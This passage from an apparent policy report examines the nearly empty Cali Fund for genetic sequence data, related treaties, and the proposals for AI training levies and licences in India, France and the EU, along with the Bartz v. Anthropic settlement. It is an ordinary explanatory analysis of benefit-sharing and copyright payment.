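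At least half of the fund's money should support Indigenous peoples and local communities, who decide for themselves what they need. The rest goes mainly to developing countries for conservation, research and the capacity to use genetic data. A company that pays at the set rates gets a certificate that it has shared its monetary benefits for that year. The fund covers only publicly available sequences, not those under contracts that don't allow public sharing.

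The rules say that companies "should" pay, which leaves payment voluntary. Mongabay's *We are walking a long path* (2024) calculates that Moderna would have owed $30 million on $30 billion of Covid-19 vaccine sales. It quotes Georgina Chandler of the Zoological Society of London, who warned that "voluntary contributions simply won't add up."

### What the fund has received

The Cali Fund opened in February 2025. By October 2026 it had received $7,085, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). The British company Prozomix had paid $5,000, the Belgian company E-BIOM $1,085, and the British company TierraViva AI $1,000. Two others had pledged a further $3,571 between them.

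A company exactly at the sales and profit thresholds would owe $50,000 a year under either rate, which is seven times the total the fund has received. The three contributors are therefore probably too small to have been expected to contribute, which would mean that none of the companies the fund was meant to collect from has paid.

### What it could raise

The fund's designers had mentioned that it might raise $1 billion a year. Makowska-Curran tested that figure using company accounts from Orbis, a commercial database. She found 21,690 companies in 100 countries that belonged to the seven sectors and met two of the three size thresholds. She calculated that if all of them paid what they would owe on their 2023 results, the fund would receive $3.6 billion a year.

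To estimate voluntary payments, she assumed that some sectors would take part more than others. Research on other voluntary schemes suggests that large, well-known companies that sell to consumers are the most likely to join, and that suppliers to other businesses have less reason to. Her central estimate is $929 million a year. The dollar amounts below are calculated from the shares of that total she reports for drug makers and for information and AI services.

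| Sector | If every company paid | Realistic voluntary payment | Share of the full amount paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmaceuticals | $950 million | $460 million | 49% |
| Information and AI services | $910 million | $100 million | 11% |
| The other five sectors | $1.75 billion | $365 million | 21% |
| Total | $3.6 billion | $929 million | 26% |

The calculation of what companies would owe looks reliable because its figure for Norway, $24.7 million, is almost the same as the $24.8 million that a Norwegian consultancy found separately. But it leaves out the United States, which has never joined the Convention, so a worldwide total would be higher. The rules also include "indirect" users of DSI without defining indirect use, so any list of eligible companies depends partly on judgement.

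The voluntary estimate is much weaker. It assumes that companies pay about half of what the drug industry would owe, but no large drug maker is known to have paid anything. At $929 million a year, the fund would take in $7,085 every four minutes. Makowska-Curran cautions that her figure assumes settled participation and will overstate the early years, because voluntary schemes usually start slowly and grow as membership becomes a mark of good conduct. The fund may still grow this way, but it has no large member yet for other companies to follow.

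Her results also suggest that a campaign for payments should start with the 100 largest contributors. They would provide 27.6% of the full total, or about $1 billion a year, which is more than the realistic scenario raises from all 21,690 companies.

### Why companies did not pay

A company gets the data whether or not it pays, and its payment supports conservation that benefits everyone, including competitors who paid nothing. Juliette Landry of IDDRI, a French research institute, told the AFP news agency that a company may well ask why it should contribute when its competitors do not. The 2024 decision invites governments to encourage payment through laws or other policies. Pakhi Das of the campaign group Plant-for-the-Planet said that no country had passed such a law or was discussing one.

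The certificate companies get for paying into the fund is of doubtful value, because a country whose own law covers sequences may still demand payment. The 2024 rules only invite governments to avoid charging twice. This weakness was partly deliberate. *COP16 adopts initial modalities for DSI multilateral mechanism with last-minute amendments* (Ramakrishnan, 2024), written for the campaigning organisation Third World Network, describes how India won late changes that helped developing countries preserve their sovereign rights over genetic resources. Those rights let a government keep charging under national law, which is sensible for a country that doubts the fund will ever pay out, but they also make the certificate less useful to the companies whose money the fund needs.

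Guilherme Cintra of the drug industry's international federation raised a different objection, saying that the fund overlaps with existing law and relies on inaccurate assumptions about how companies use data to discover medicines. He was probably objecting in part to basing payments on total revenue, since a company pays the same percentage whether genetic databases were essential to its best-selling drug or played no part in it.

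A drug maker with $50 billion in sales could owe the Cali Fund $50 million a year. By Van Vooren and Gevrenova's figures, that is far more than such a company usually spends on complying with access and benefit-sharing rules, and joining the fund would save little of that cost because physical samples would still need permits. Simpler paperwork is therefore a poor reason for a big company to join.

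Vishaish Uppal of WWF-India says companies also want safeguards on how the fund spends their money. The concern may be sincere, but it cannot explain much by itself, because a company worried about misuse could have made a small first payment, and almost none did.

### The Yerevan conference

Governments met again in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. Three days before the meeting ended, the conference president invited ministers to settle the remaining disputes. In his letter, the COP17 Presidency's *Ministerial Consultation on the Item 11-Digital Sequence Information on Genetic Resources (DSI)*, he asked whether the fund should start work now or wait for more refined rules. He then submitted a draft decision, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, which mostly called for starting now and postponing the difficult parts.

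| Question for ministers | President's draft decision |
|---|---|
| Should companies pay on all their revenue, or only on products that use DSI? | Keep the rates of 1% of profit or 0.1% of revenue, and commission a study of payments based on products and services |
| Should the fund issue certificates now? | Issue yearly certificates on a transitional basis while work on their legal effect continues |
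| Should the fund pay out now? | Allow payments before the next conference only if the fund reaches $150 million |

The draft also set up a working group, open to all governments, to develop the system further and report to the next conference, in Ecuador in 2028. The group depended on funding. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that countries approved all the major texts at the closing session on October 31, though the adopted wording on DSI may differ from the president's draft.

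Payment stays voluntary under the draft. Certificates could still help if national governments decide to recognise them, and the draft includes a question to governments about what that would require. In the meantime, the draft sets no penalty for companies that don't pay. The threshold for paying out is also more than 20,000 times what the fund had received.

The Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) reports nearly $2 billion in new biodiversity funding announced at Yerevan, from sources that included an international environment fund and an effort to attract private investors. This funding was not payment for data, but its availability means that lack of interest in biodiversity does not explain the shortfall.

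Some critics would object to the bargain even if companies started paying. The CBD Alliance, a network of civil society groups, warned in Forest & Finance's *Closing statement on the outcomes of CBD COP17* (2026) that the system must not become "another route for extracting, digitising and commercialising" genetic resources without prior informed consent. The Cali Fund offers communities money but no way to refuse the use of a sequence once it is public. Objecting to a patent on its medicinal plant would not change what a community gets from the fund.

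### AI models trained on genomes

Biological AI models learn from sequences much as a language model learns from text. One common method trains the model to fill in hidden parts of a protein or stretch of DNA, and another trains it to predict each letter from the ones before it. The model learns which combinations occur in living things and can generate new ones. Evo 2, which the American non-profit Arc Institute released in 2025, was trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA from across the tree of life. ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, generated a glowing protein that matched its closest known relative at only 58% of positions.

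That protein shows why many people fear that AI will make benefits impossible to trace. When a company copies a gene from a database, an investigator can compare the product with published sequences and often find the source. A designed protein may have no close match. Its properties depend on patterns the model learned from a vast number of organisms, and removing any one of them from the training data would probably change nothing, so a share based on each country's contribution would be close to arbitrary.

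The Cali Fund was designed to work without tracing genetic data, so a cosmetics company owes the same whether it found an ingredient in a database or got it from a model. But AI makes it harder to decide who is a user. Suppose a developer downloads public genomes to train a model, and a drug maker pays to query the model without downloading any sequences itself. Both could owe money if the drug maker counts as an indirect user, but the meaning of "direct and indirect use" was still open for comment in the Yerevan draft.

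The proposal to charge only for products that use DSI would again require someone to trace which products used it. That may seem fairer to a drug maker whose best-selling medicine was developed without public genomes, but the company would hold most of the evidence. Even an honest company might not know whether an AI-designed product depended on DSI, because the model's developer may not have disclosed its training data. Total revenue is a crude basis for payment, but an auditor can check it.

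Benefit-sharing contracts can still work for biological AI if a company keeps its data private. Basecamp Research, based in London, collects samples under agreements that promise its partners a share of revenue, and trains models on its own database. It knows where each sample came from, and outsiders cannot download the data and avoid the terms. However, other scientists cannot use the data freely either. A newspaper makes the same trade-off when it sells its archive to one developer and puts it behind a paywall for everyone else.

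### The high seas and pandemics

Two other treaties deal with copyable genetic data by charging different people. The High Seas Treaty, in force since January 17, 2026, covers organisms from waters beyond any country's control and their genetic sequences. No country owns these organisms, so researchers have no provider to ask for consent. Instead, they notify an international register, which issues an identifier to accompany the samples and data.

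Rich countries that have joined the treaty must pay into a fund regardless of who uses the data. The starting amount is half of what each contributes to the treaty's ordinary budget, so a government that contributes $1 million would pay another $500,000. This avoids having to persuade thousands of companies to pay, and governments can agree later on a charge linked to use. Until then, taxpayers pay instead of users. The treaty also covers data that scientists collected before it took effect, unless a country opted out of that rule when it joined.

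The World Health Organization (WHO) pandemic agreement, which governments adopted in May 2025, provides for sharing vaccines as well as money. Countries would quickly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to provide the WHO with 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests as they produced them, donating at least half of that share. Governments left the details to an annex they planned to finish by May 2026, and the agreement cannot open for signature until they adopt the annex. One dispute has been whether people who download pathogen sequences should have to identify themselves. If they can stay anonymous, a manufacturer could use the data to design a vaccine without joining the scheme.

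Under a 2011 framework for pandemic flu, the WHO already collects a combined $28 million a year from vaccine makers and other companies that use its network of flu laboratories. The network studies circulating viruses and gives manufacturers strains suitable for making vaccines. These companies therefore have a continuing relationship with the WHO and a reason to keep it good, unlike anonymous users of a sequence database.

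### Copying or voluntary payment?

The Cali Fund has never had a legal power to charge, so its $7,085 is not evidence that nobody can charge for data that anyone can copy. Users of the Plant Treaty's pool sign a contract to get physical seeds, which can run out, yet they have paid very little because the terms make payment easy to avoid. South Africa's rooibos processors do pay for knowledge that had long been public, because the law gave them little choice. In these cases, whether payment was compulsory mattered more than whether the resource could run out.

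Landry told AFP that the small sum is not enough to judge whether the Cali Fund is a success or a failure. That is fair, since the fund is less than two years old and was still working out its certificates. But the sum does cast some doubt on voluntary payment, because large companies could have paid at any time and could have used the formula to work out how much.

Copying also explains why governments gave up on tracing sequences. A sequence can pass through many hands and mix with millions of others, and compulsory payment would not make it easier to trace. Governments gave up on consent for published sequences because a country that refused could not recall the copies. A country can still set conditions before a sample leaves its territory or a sequence goes online. Text in a training dataset raises the same problems. A pooled charge would avoid the need for tracing, but it could not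 restore an author's right to refuse.

Copying also makes voluntary payment less likely. A mine owner can stop deliveries to a customer who does not pay, and the WHO's flu network has something new to offer every season. The Cali Fund can offer only a certificate, because the databases must stay open to everyone. Governments that want both open data and payment have to press users to pay by some means other than withholding the data, such as a tax or a condition on selling the product.

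## What would a levy or statutory licence on AI training charge?

Company payments to the Cali Fund are voluntary. Four proposals from late 2025 and 2026 would legally require AI developers to pay. DPIIT's *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025), an Indian government committee's paper, recommends a statutory licence, under which developers could train on works without permission but would owe a set payment. The French AI developer Mistral proposes a levy on AI companies' revenue in Europe, as does *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), from the think tank Open Future. The economist Joshua Gans proposes that developers compensate only creators who can prove large losses. None of the proposals is law, and each leaves an important number unspecified.

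| | India | Mistral | Open Future | Gans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers payment | Earning money from a trained AI system | Selling or deploying a model in Europe | Selling access in the EU to a model trained on public content | A creator's loss above a threshold |
| Base | Worldwide revenue from the system | Revenue in Europe | EU revenue from model access | The creator's lost profit |
| Rate | Not set | Reports range from 1% to 5% | Not set | The whole loss, above an unspecified threshold |
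| Can owners refuse? | No | Not for material online | Only by restricting access | No |
| What developers get | A right to train on anything they can lawfully access | Protection from lawsuits over training | Freedom to train despite opt-outs | Freedom to train, with no fixed damages for training copies |

### India's mandatory licence

DPIIT is the department that oversees India's Copyright Office. Open Future's *India proposes “One Nation One License One Payment”* (2025) called DPIIT's plan probably the most comprehensive attempt by any government to set up payment for AI training.

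The committee rejected the plans preferred by the two industries it consulted. Every content-industry group wanted voluntary licences, while most technology companies wanted an exception that would let them train for free. The committee thought voluntary licences were impractical because the internet may hold work by a billion copyright owners. It also thought voluntary licences would favour established developers, who already have the data, over new ones, who would have to negotiate for it. It rejected free training because creators would get nothing from systems that compete with them. It argued that a European-style opt-out mainly helps large companies, since small creators may not know that they need to opt out and cannot check whether developers comply.

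Under the committee's plan, a developer could train on any work it can lawfully access without breaking through a paywall or technical lock. It would owe nothing until the system began earning money, and would then pay a fixed share of its gross worldwide revenue from the system every year. At a hypothetical rate of 2%, a start-up whose system earned $200,000 in a year would pay $4,000.

The money would go to a new non-profit, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training. Developers would tell the collective what types of work they had used and where they got them, but would not have to list each work. A government-appointed committee would set the rate and review it every three years, and anyone affected could challenge the rate in court.

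DPIIT chose a flat rate because nobody can reliably measure what one work adds to a model. It considered the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each contributor adds to every possible combination of the others, but doubted that it could capture the interactions inside a neural network. It cites two Indian precedents for a flat rate. FM radio stations had to pay music owners 2% of their advertising revenue, and companies that sell products made from India's biological resources owe a percentage of the factory price.

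Neither precedent shows what the rate for AI should be. The working paper also quotes a report for the European Parliament, which recommends the lowest rate that keeps creators supplying new work. That is a sensible economic target, but officials would have to estimate how much less work creators would produce without payment, and that amount probably differs between novels and news.

The royalty would also apply to developers already selling trained models. The committee calls this a correction, not a punishment, and argues that new developers would otherwise pay a cost that their older rivals had avoided. Money may be the only practical remedy for past training. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) describes a French competition case in which Google said that its opt-out worked only for the future and that it could not remove sites from models it had already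 trained.

Nasscom, the trade body for India's technology industry, had members on the committee and dissented. It wanted developers to be free to mine public web pages unless the owner opted out in a machine-readable form. For everything else, developers would follow contract terms. The Northlines, a regional newspaper, reports that Nasscom called the mandatory royalty a "tax or levy on innovation". The electronics and IT ministry supported the plan but wanted to exempt developers whose revenue fell below a threshold. The committee refused because small companies would already pay less under a percentage royalty.

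Little has happened since. The committee had promised a second paper, on who owns AI output, by February 2026, but still had not prepared it in October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

### Two levies on European sales

Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, proposed in the *Financial Times* in March 2026 that every company selling AI models in Europe pay a share of its revenue, wherever it is based. A central fund would spend the money on new content and on Europe's cultural sectors. In return, copyright owners could no longer sue developers for training on material available online. Tech.eu's *AI model giants should pay a levy to operate in Europe* quotes his complaint that European developers work in a "fragmented legal environment" while American and Chinese developers face permissive copyright rules or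 none.

The rate is uncertain. One reported range is 1–1.5% of European revenue, but Tech.eu mentions a report of 1–5%, which Mistral did not confirm.

Mistral would also have to pay the levy, but it would be safe from lawsuits over training, and its larger American competitors would pay far more in total. These advantages explain why an AI company would ask for a levy, but they don't make it a bad idea. Mensch says companies would still need licences for uses beyond training, such as showing a newspaper's articles in a chatbot.

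Open Future published its more detailed version in November 2026, after consulting the AI developers Mistral and Black Forest Labs. It argues that licensing deals mostly connect the largest developers with the largest copyright owners, and leave out small companies on both sides. Its levy would apply when a company sells access in the EU to a model trained on publicly available content. Creators and other rightsholders would have a legal claim to payment that they could not sign away, whereas Mistral's fund would choose which cultural projects to support.

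In exchange, creators would lose the EU opt-out for training on publicly available content. They could still keep work out of training by placing it behind a paywall or other access control. This suits a newspaper with subscribers better than a poet who wants everyone to read her work but doesn't want developers to train on it. She would have to accept the training or lose readers. The rule might also encourage more sites to restrict access, even though one argument for payment is that it could keep them open.

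The proposed levy would not cover pages that a chatbot fetches to answer a question, so publishers could still negotiate over AI summaries.

### Gans and compensation for losses

Gans set out his alternative, "Permission to Learn", in the *Network Law Review* in October 2026. Developers could train on anything without permission. Once a model was in use, a creator could claim compensation for lost profit, which Brinsa (2026), in *Involuntary Credit*, describes as the difference between what she would have earned if the AI had never existed and what she actually earns:

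loss = profit without the AI − actual profit

payment = nothing, if the loss is below the threshold

payment = the whole loss, if it reaches the threshold

Suppose the threshold is $10,000 and an illustrator used to make a profit of $40,000 a year. She gets nothing if her profit falls to $33,000, but if it falls to $28,000 she gets the full $12,000, not just the $2,000 above the threshold. A small difference in measured loss can therefore decide whether she gets a large payment or none, which gives both sides a strong reason to argue over the estimate.

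The proposal builds on an economic model in which there are too many works for developers and copyright owners to negotiate. Gans finds that compensation after the event can produce more expected social benefit than either full copyright or none. Developers can train freely when the harm is small, and creators keep investing in new work because they expect compensation if the harm is large. Developers also have a reason to stop their models from reproducing the works they trained on.

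The model assumes everyone can see how much each creator has lost once the AI is in use. But a novelist would have to separate the effect of a chatbot from those of changing tastes, a weak economy and her own last book. Brinsa objects that she might need an expert to prove her loss when the loss has left her unable to afford one. Gans concedes that smaller creators "may struggle to obtain what they are owed". If an expert costs $15,000, the illustrator has no reason to claim her $12,000. A developer that knows this has less reason to prevent the harm, so expensive claims weaken both incentives in the model.

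His proposal directly addresses the competition that most worries professional creators. The illustrator could claim compensation for clients who switched to an image generator, whereas a levy charges the same whether or not anyone lost work. But people who wrote for free, such as the volunteers who answered questions on Stack Overflow, have no profit to lose, so they would get nothing even if AI caused the site to close.

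Another risk is that only half of the plan becomes law. American courts could decide without Congress that training is fair use, but compensation would need legislation. Gans has made his argument about market harm in a brief in the copyright litigation against OpenAI, and OpenAI has included it among excerpts from filings that support fair use. If OpenAI wins and Congress does nothing, creators will lose their claim over training and get no compensation scheme in return.

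### Policy in Europe and Australia

The European Commission is considering whether to change copyright law. The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026) reports that it opened a consultation in September 2026 and gave developers, copyright owners and others until November 3 to reply. Open Future points out that the Commission has two conflicting aims, to improve payment for creators and to give developers easier access to creators' work. A levy could serve both aims, but only if creators accepted money in place of the right to refuse the use of their work.

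According to *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*, the European Parliament opposes a global licence to train in return for a flat payment, but wants a solution for past use. The member who drafted its position suggested an immediate fee of 5–7% of worldwide turnover for that past use. This is several times the rate reported for Mistral's levy, partly because it is meant to pay for years of past copying.

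National governments are also pressing for payment. Germany and ten other countries called for new copyright rules in mid-November (Euronews, *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules*, 2026). By December 3, thirteen countries had joined a German-led call to make AI companies pay creators, according to Satellifacts' *UE / Droit d'auteur* (2026).

According to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Tax Targets Publisher-Competing AI Output*, Germany's plan would charge for AI output that competes directly with human work. Creators who allowed unrestricted training would receive royalties through collecting societies, which gather copyright payments and pass them on. Those who opted out would negotiate their own licences. The plan keeps the right to refuse and ties payment to the main source of harm, but Germany has not said how to calculate the fee or what counts as direct competition. For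 example, a chatbot's summary of a news story probably competes with the newspaper, but it is less clear whether a birthday poem competes with poets.

Australia has no general exception for text and data mining. A government advisory body raised the idea of one in August 2025, and the government ruled it out that October. The government then asked a group of creative and technology organisations to consider whether Australia should set up a paid collective licence or leave licensing to voluntary deals. Developers in Australia cannot rely on an exception like the EU's, but the decision did not set a rate or require anyone to buy a licence.

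### Royalties and private-copying levies

Many European countries already charge for copying that they cannot monitor. People may copy music and films for their own use, and the companies that make or import recording devices pay a fee, which they usually pass on in the price. Germany began this in 1965, when tape recorders had made it impossible to police copying at home. Copyright owners cannot forbid the copying, but collecting societies distribute the money to them without knowing what each buyer copied.

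Open Future's scheme is very close to this. The law would allow the copying, the company selling the product would pay, and collecting societies would pass on most of the money. Mistral's levy would work the same way at the point of sale, but because individual creators would have no claim to the money, it looks more like a tax for the arts. Creative Commons, the organisation behind the licences on much openly shared work, also favours a levy without an individual right to payment, and its *Key Issues* (2026) proposes using one to support open information.

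India's plan has more in common with a resource royalty, because it takes a share of gross revenue rather than profit. The committee makes the link explicit by drawing a comparison with biological resources. But unlike a state, which can refuse to let a company drill, an Indian author could not refuse to let a company train on her book.

Gans's payments resemble the compensation an oil company owes a farmer for polluting his field, because both depend on the damage and not on how much the company extracted or earned.

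Unlike a royalty on ore, none of the four AI charges rises with the amount of material a developer takes. Under a revenue levy, two developers with the same sales owe the same amount, even if one trained on ten times as much text. That is reasonable if the purpose is to support new work, but it fits less well with the idea that each author is owed something for each use.

### What different rates would raise

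Anthropic earned $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune described in November. At that pace it earns $68 billion a year. Fortune reported in December that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, which brings the total for the two companies to about $118 billion a year.

If a fifth of this money came from Europe, European revenue would be $23.6 billion. The one-fifth share is an assumption, used only to show the scale of a European levy.

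| Charge on the two companies | Yearly amount |
|---|---|
| 0.1% of worldwide revenue | $118 million |
| 1% of worldwide revenue | $1.18 billion |
| 2% of worldwide revenue | $2.36 billion |
| 1–1.5% of European revenue | $236–354 million |
| 5% of European revenue | $1.18 billion |
| 5–7% of worldwide revenue | $5.9–8.3 billion |

The lowest amount is about twice what Google pays each year for Reddit's archive. The highest is about 70 times the lowest, so the choice of rate and base matters far more than most of the legal details.

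The two revenue figures are not quite comparable. When a customer buys a model through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the whole sale as revenue, but OpenAI's $50 billion does not count partner sales in full. In September, newspapers reported a figure for OpenAI that did, which was $70 billion. With that figure, the combined total would be $138 billion, and a 1% charge would raise another $200 million without any change in what customers paid. A law would have to specify whether the developer or the cloud company owes the levy on such sales. Otherwise, both could pay, or each could claim that the other should.

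Other companies would add to the total, but their AI revenue can be hard to identify. Google puts AI answers in its search engine, which earns money from advertising, and users don't pay separately for the model. If only direct sales of model access counted, Google could owe little on one of the most widely used AI products. Open Future says it has not settled how to measure "deemed model access", which presumably means a company's use of a model inside its own product instead of selling access to it.

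A charge on profit would currently raise nothing from Anthropic or OpenAI. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, and OpenAI reportedly had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Under the Cali Fund's formula, both could choose to pay on profit and owe nothing. The size of a profit or loss also depends heavily on accounting. Anthropic's third-quarter net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly because of a charge on convertible notes that had little to do with the cost of running its models.

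A charge on revenue avoids this problem, but it takes money from companies that are already losing it. A 1% charge on all of OpenAI's revenue would cost it $500 million a year, which is small next to its adjusted operating losses, now running at about $44 billion a year. A small company that resells a model at a thin margin would find the same 1% much harder to pay.

Revenue also changes faster than a committee can adjust the rate. Anthropic's quarterly revenue has grown about twelvefold from $1.4 billion a year earlier. A 1% charge would have risen from $56 million a year to $680 million, although the cost of supporting writers would hardly have changed. A government that wanted only to keep creators working would have needed to cut the rate sharply within months, but India's committee would review it every three years.

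### A tax under another name

Wolters Kluwer's *Remuneration for use of works in text and data mining* says the debate is moving from whether developers should pay to how. Arul George Scaria, a law professor in Bengaluru, thinks India skipped the first question. When a radio station plays a song without permission, it clearly infringes copyright, and a statutory licence replaces the owner's right to sue. But no Indian court had decided that AI training was infringement. If training is already legal, the licence would charge developers for permission they don't need. He argues that this charge would be a tax on developers, and that the government should call it one and share the money with more people than just copyright owners.

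The Delhi High Court's interim ruling for OpenAI in July 2026 strengthened his argument, since the judge treated training as fair dealing. An appeal could reverse the ruling. Developers would be paying for legal certainty, which is worth more to them when they expect to lose in court. For example, a developer with a one-in-ten chance of owing $10 billion might pay up to $1 billion to remove the risk, but one that has already won would gain little by paying.

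Supporters can reply that parliaments often create new rights to payment, and do not need to show that the conduct was already illegal. But supporters then need another reason for the payment. DPIIT's reason is that creators will produce less if AI competes with them and they get nothing. Scaria objects that DPIIT provides no evidence of this. DPIIT's working paper does cite research that found a 30% fall in writing jobs posted on a freelancing site after ChatGPT's release. This shows that some writers lost work, which is a serious harm, but not that people are writing fewer books or articles.

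A levy would be harder to pass in the EU if it counted as a tax. Tax laws there generally need the agreement of every member state, so a single country with a large technology industry could block it. Copyright laws can pass with a qualified majority of governments and the Parliament's approval, which may be one reason why Open Future bases its plan on copyright law and rules for selling products in the EU.

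Payment through copyright also limits who can benefit. Bot Populi's *who pays for the commons* supports India's proposal to charge companies when they earn money from AI, but criticises the plan for paying only registered copyright owners and ignoring shared resources such as Wikipedia. A government could use a tax to support anyone it chose.

### Losing the power to refuse

Compulsory licences are based on the assumption that most creators mainly want money. SpicyIP's *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments* (2026) disputes this and cites an informal survey in Spain, where the government had drafted a plan for collective AI licences. Authors there said they would rather developers did not use their work at all. The survey probably attracted people with strong views, but its result is consistent with the interviews in which almost all creative workers wanted developers to ask them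 first.

DPIIT replies that a right to refuse would make AI worse and help few creators. If many owners withheld their work, developers would rely on whatever was cheap and legally safe, and models could become more biased. One novelist's refusal also does little to protect her. But these arguments do not address the objection of an author who does not want to take part even if she is paid.

Owners with valuable archives would lose money as well as control. OpenAI has signed deals with Associated Press, News Corp and others, and a newspaper can ask for a higher price if it can refuse a deal. Under India's plan, a developer that could already read the articles lawfully would have no reason to pay the newspaper separately for training on them. The newspaper could still charge for access to a closed archive, but it is unclear how much. Scaria gives the example of someone with a personal subscription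 to a legal database whose terms allow only private reading. If that subscription counts as "lawful access", a developer might train on the whole database for the price of one personal subscription.

Germany's two tracks avoid much of this problem because owners who opt out can still bargain. But developers would again have to find out who has opted out, which is the work a compulsory licence is supposed to remove.

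### Small companies and open models

A share of revenue is easier on a start-up than a fee it must pay before training, but a company with ten employees would still have to work out which sales count, report its training data and deal with the collecting body. India's plan has no minimum revenue, so a company could spend more on the paperwork than it owes. The minimum the IT ministry suggested would fix this and cost the fund very little. If the first $10 million of each company's revenue were exempt, OpenAI's payment at 1% would fall by only $100,000.

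Open Future would exempt research and the free release of open-weight models, which anyone can download, under open-source licences. If a cloud company then sold access to one of these models, the sale would trigger the levy, so the company earning the income would pay. Open Future admits that it has not decided exactly where the exemption would end.

India's plan would be harder for open developers to follow. A developer that licenses its system to others would have to make sure that either it or its licensees paid the royalty. A developer with ten business customers could manage this through a contract with each, but it would be close to impossible once thousands of strangers had downloaded the model and some had built it into products in other countries. Developers might stop releasing open models in India, which would hurt the small companies that the committee hoped to help.

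### Would developers leave?

In his Meta-funded brief for the Lisbon Council, Biga warns that AI companies can easily move to countries with more permissive rules. He adds that early mandatory fees could hold back the industry and leave creators with less to share later. Meta has an interest in this conclusion because it would have to pay a European levy, but the concern about relocation is reasonable for any rule that applies where training takes place.

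Mistral and Open Future would instead charge companies for their sales in Europe wherever they trained their models, so a company could avoid the levy only by giving up its European customers. Few would do so at 1%. If a developer passed on the whole charge, a €20 monthly subscription would rise by 20 cents. Biga's GDP estimate is for a rule requiring developers to get permission first, so it does not measure the effect of such a levy. Open Future's plan would give developers access to more public text than they have now.

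India's plan is more likely to drive companies away, because it would charge a share of worldwide revenue. Suppose a developer earns $50 billion worldwide, including $400 million from India. A 1% royalty would cost it $500 million, more than all its Indian sales, so it would save money by leaving the country. The problem would grow if other countries copied the plan, since twenty countries each charging 1% would together take a fifth of the company's worldwide revenue. A 1% charge on local sales could never take more than 1% of that revenue in total, however many countries adopted it.

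## Who would receive the money?

A 1% charge on the worldwide revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI would raise about $1.18 billion a year. Separate rules for dividing the money would determine whether any of it reached a novelist, a Wikipedia editor or a Māori speaker. Developers have already paid large sums for human writing, but in most of the known deals the writers received a small share or nothing.

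### The Bartz settlement

The largest payment so far is the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Judge Alsup had held that training was fair use but keeping pirated books was not, and the settlement covers only the piracy. Under his reasoning, a developer that bought and scanned the same books would owe their authors nothing beyond the cover price.

The Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* counts 482,460 eligible works. Authors and publishers claimed 449,731 of them, according to the *Status Report* that their lawyers, Class Counsel, filed in September 2026. The settlement pays the same amount for every work, however well it sold. After legal fees and costs, the first instalment is $2,203.56 per work. Anthropic's final $450 million payment should add a little over $900, for a total of roughly $3,100.

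The court gave final approval to the Anthropic copyright settlement on July 20, 2026, and the settlement's official website listed the week of November 23 as the expected date for the first payments. The last instalment is due within 30 days of Anthropic's stock-market listing, which the Authors Guild says took place in mid-November.

Many of the books that Anthropic downloaded do not qualify for payment. Anthropic copied more than seven million files from pirate libraries. Many were duplicates, and others were excluded for reasons unrelated to their value for training. A book qualified only if someone had registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. American law allows fixed damages only for works registered in time, and the threat of those damages made the claims expensive. Some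 authors missed out because their publishers had not registered their books in time. Macmillan has offered to compensate its own authors for this.

The Anthropic settlement splits the money for an ordinary trade or university press book equally between author and publisher, unless one of them asks for a different share. Self-published authors and those who have recovered their rights keep all of it. Textbooks have no default split, and Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) reports that the educational publishers Wiley and Pearson claimed 75% to 90% of the money. One *For Dummies* author complained that Wiley had claimed 90% by classifying the series as educational, though ordinary bookshops sell it.

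The division went badly at first, even with a public list of books and a simple default. In September, authors found that publishers had claimed all the money for books still in print, or half of it for books whose rights had returned to the author years before. One author found 16 such claims. Writer Beware attributes most of these to poor records or confusion over a bulk form, and many publishers corrected them. But strangers had also claimed some books, and authors who fixed an error online often found it there again on their next visit, because staff had to review every correction by hand. Disputes the parties cannot settle go to a court-appointed special master. Most of the web lacks the named authors, contracts and registration numbers that these books had.

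### Deals that bypass the writers

Voluntary licences have usually not shared revenue with the writers. In *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026) collected 73 publicly known data deals. Only six mentioned sharing revenue with contributors, and only one of those gave an amount, $2,500. Among the deals without revenue sharing, those that disclosed a price totalled $677.3 million.

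These figures probably understate what creators receive, since 57 of the 73 deals disclosed no price and creators may privately receive a share of the money from some of them. A missing royalty also means different things in different deals. For example, News Corp's journalists earn salaries, which its agreement with OpenAI, worth roughly $250 million over five years, may help fund.

Jia and colleagues write that Reddit had made $203 million from data licences by early 2024 and paid none of it to the volunteers who wrote the content. The volunteers did receive nothing, but Reddit's share-offering document describes the $203 million as the total value of contracts lasting two to three years, so most of the cash had yet to arrive.

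Stronger copyright would not necessarily get money to creators. In October 2026 Elena Izyumenko, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, published a paper on whether creators have a human right to payment for AI training. *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that she thinks it fair for creators to share in the value of generative AI, but disputes the assumption that licence fees achieve this. Authors, musicians and actors often transfer their rights to publishers, record labels and studios, so a law that makes developers pay the copyright holder can leave the creator "with little or nothing".

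In March 2026 the European Parliament called unlicensed training a violation of creators' fundamental rights. Izyumenko replies that the relevant 1966 UN covenant protects a person's interests in work "of which [she or] he is the author". A record label can own a song without having written it, so politicians who invoke this right need to show that the money reaches authors.

Rijo reports that she also finds weaknesses in the usual remedies. A cultural levy could pay for theatres and festivals without paying anyone whose work a developer used. A personal right to payment would pay individuals, but the sums might be tiny. Christophe Geiger, another European copyright scholar, favours the personal right. According to Scaria, he wants authors to receive a statutory payment directly when their work is used for commercial training, and he points out that existing European schemes of this kind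 sometimes give producers half the money.
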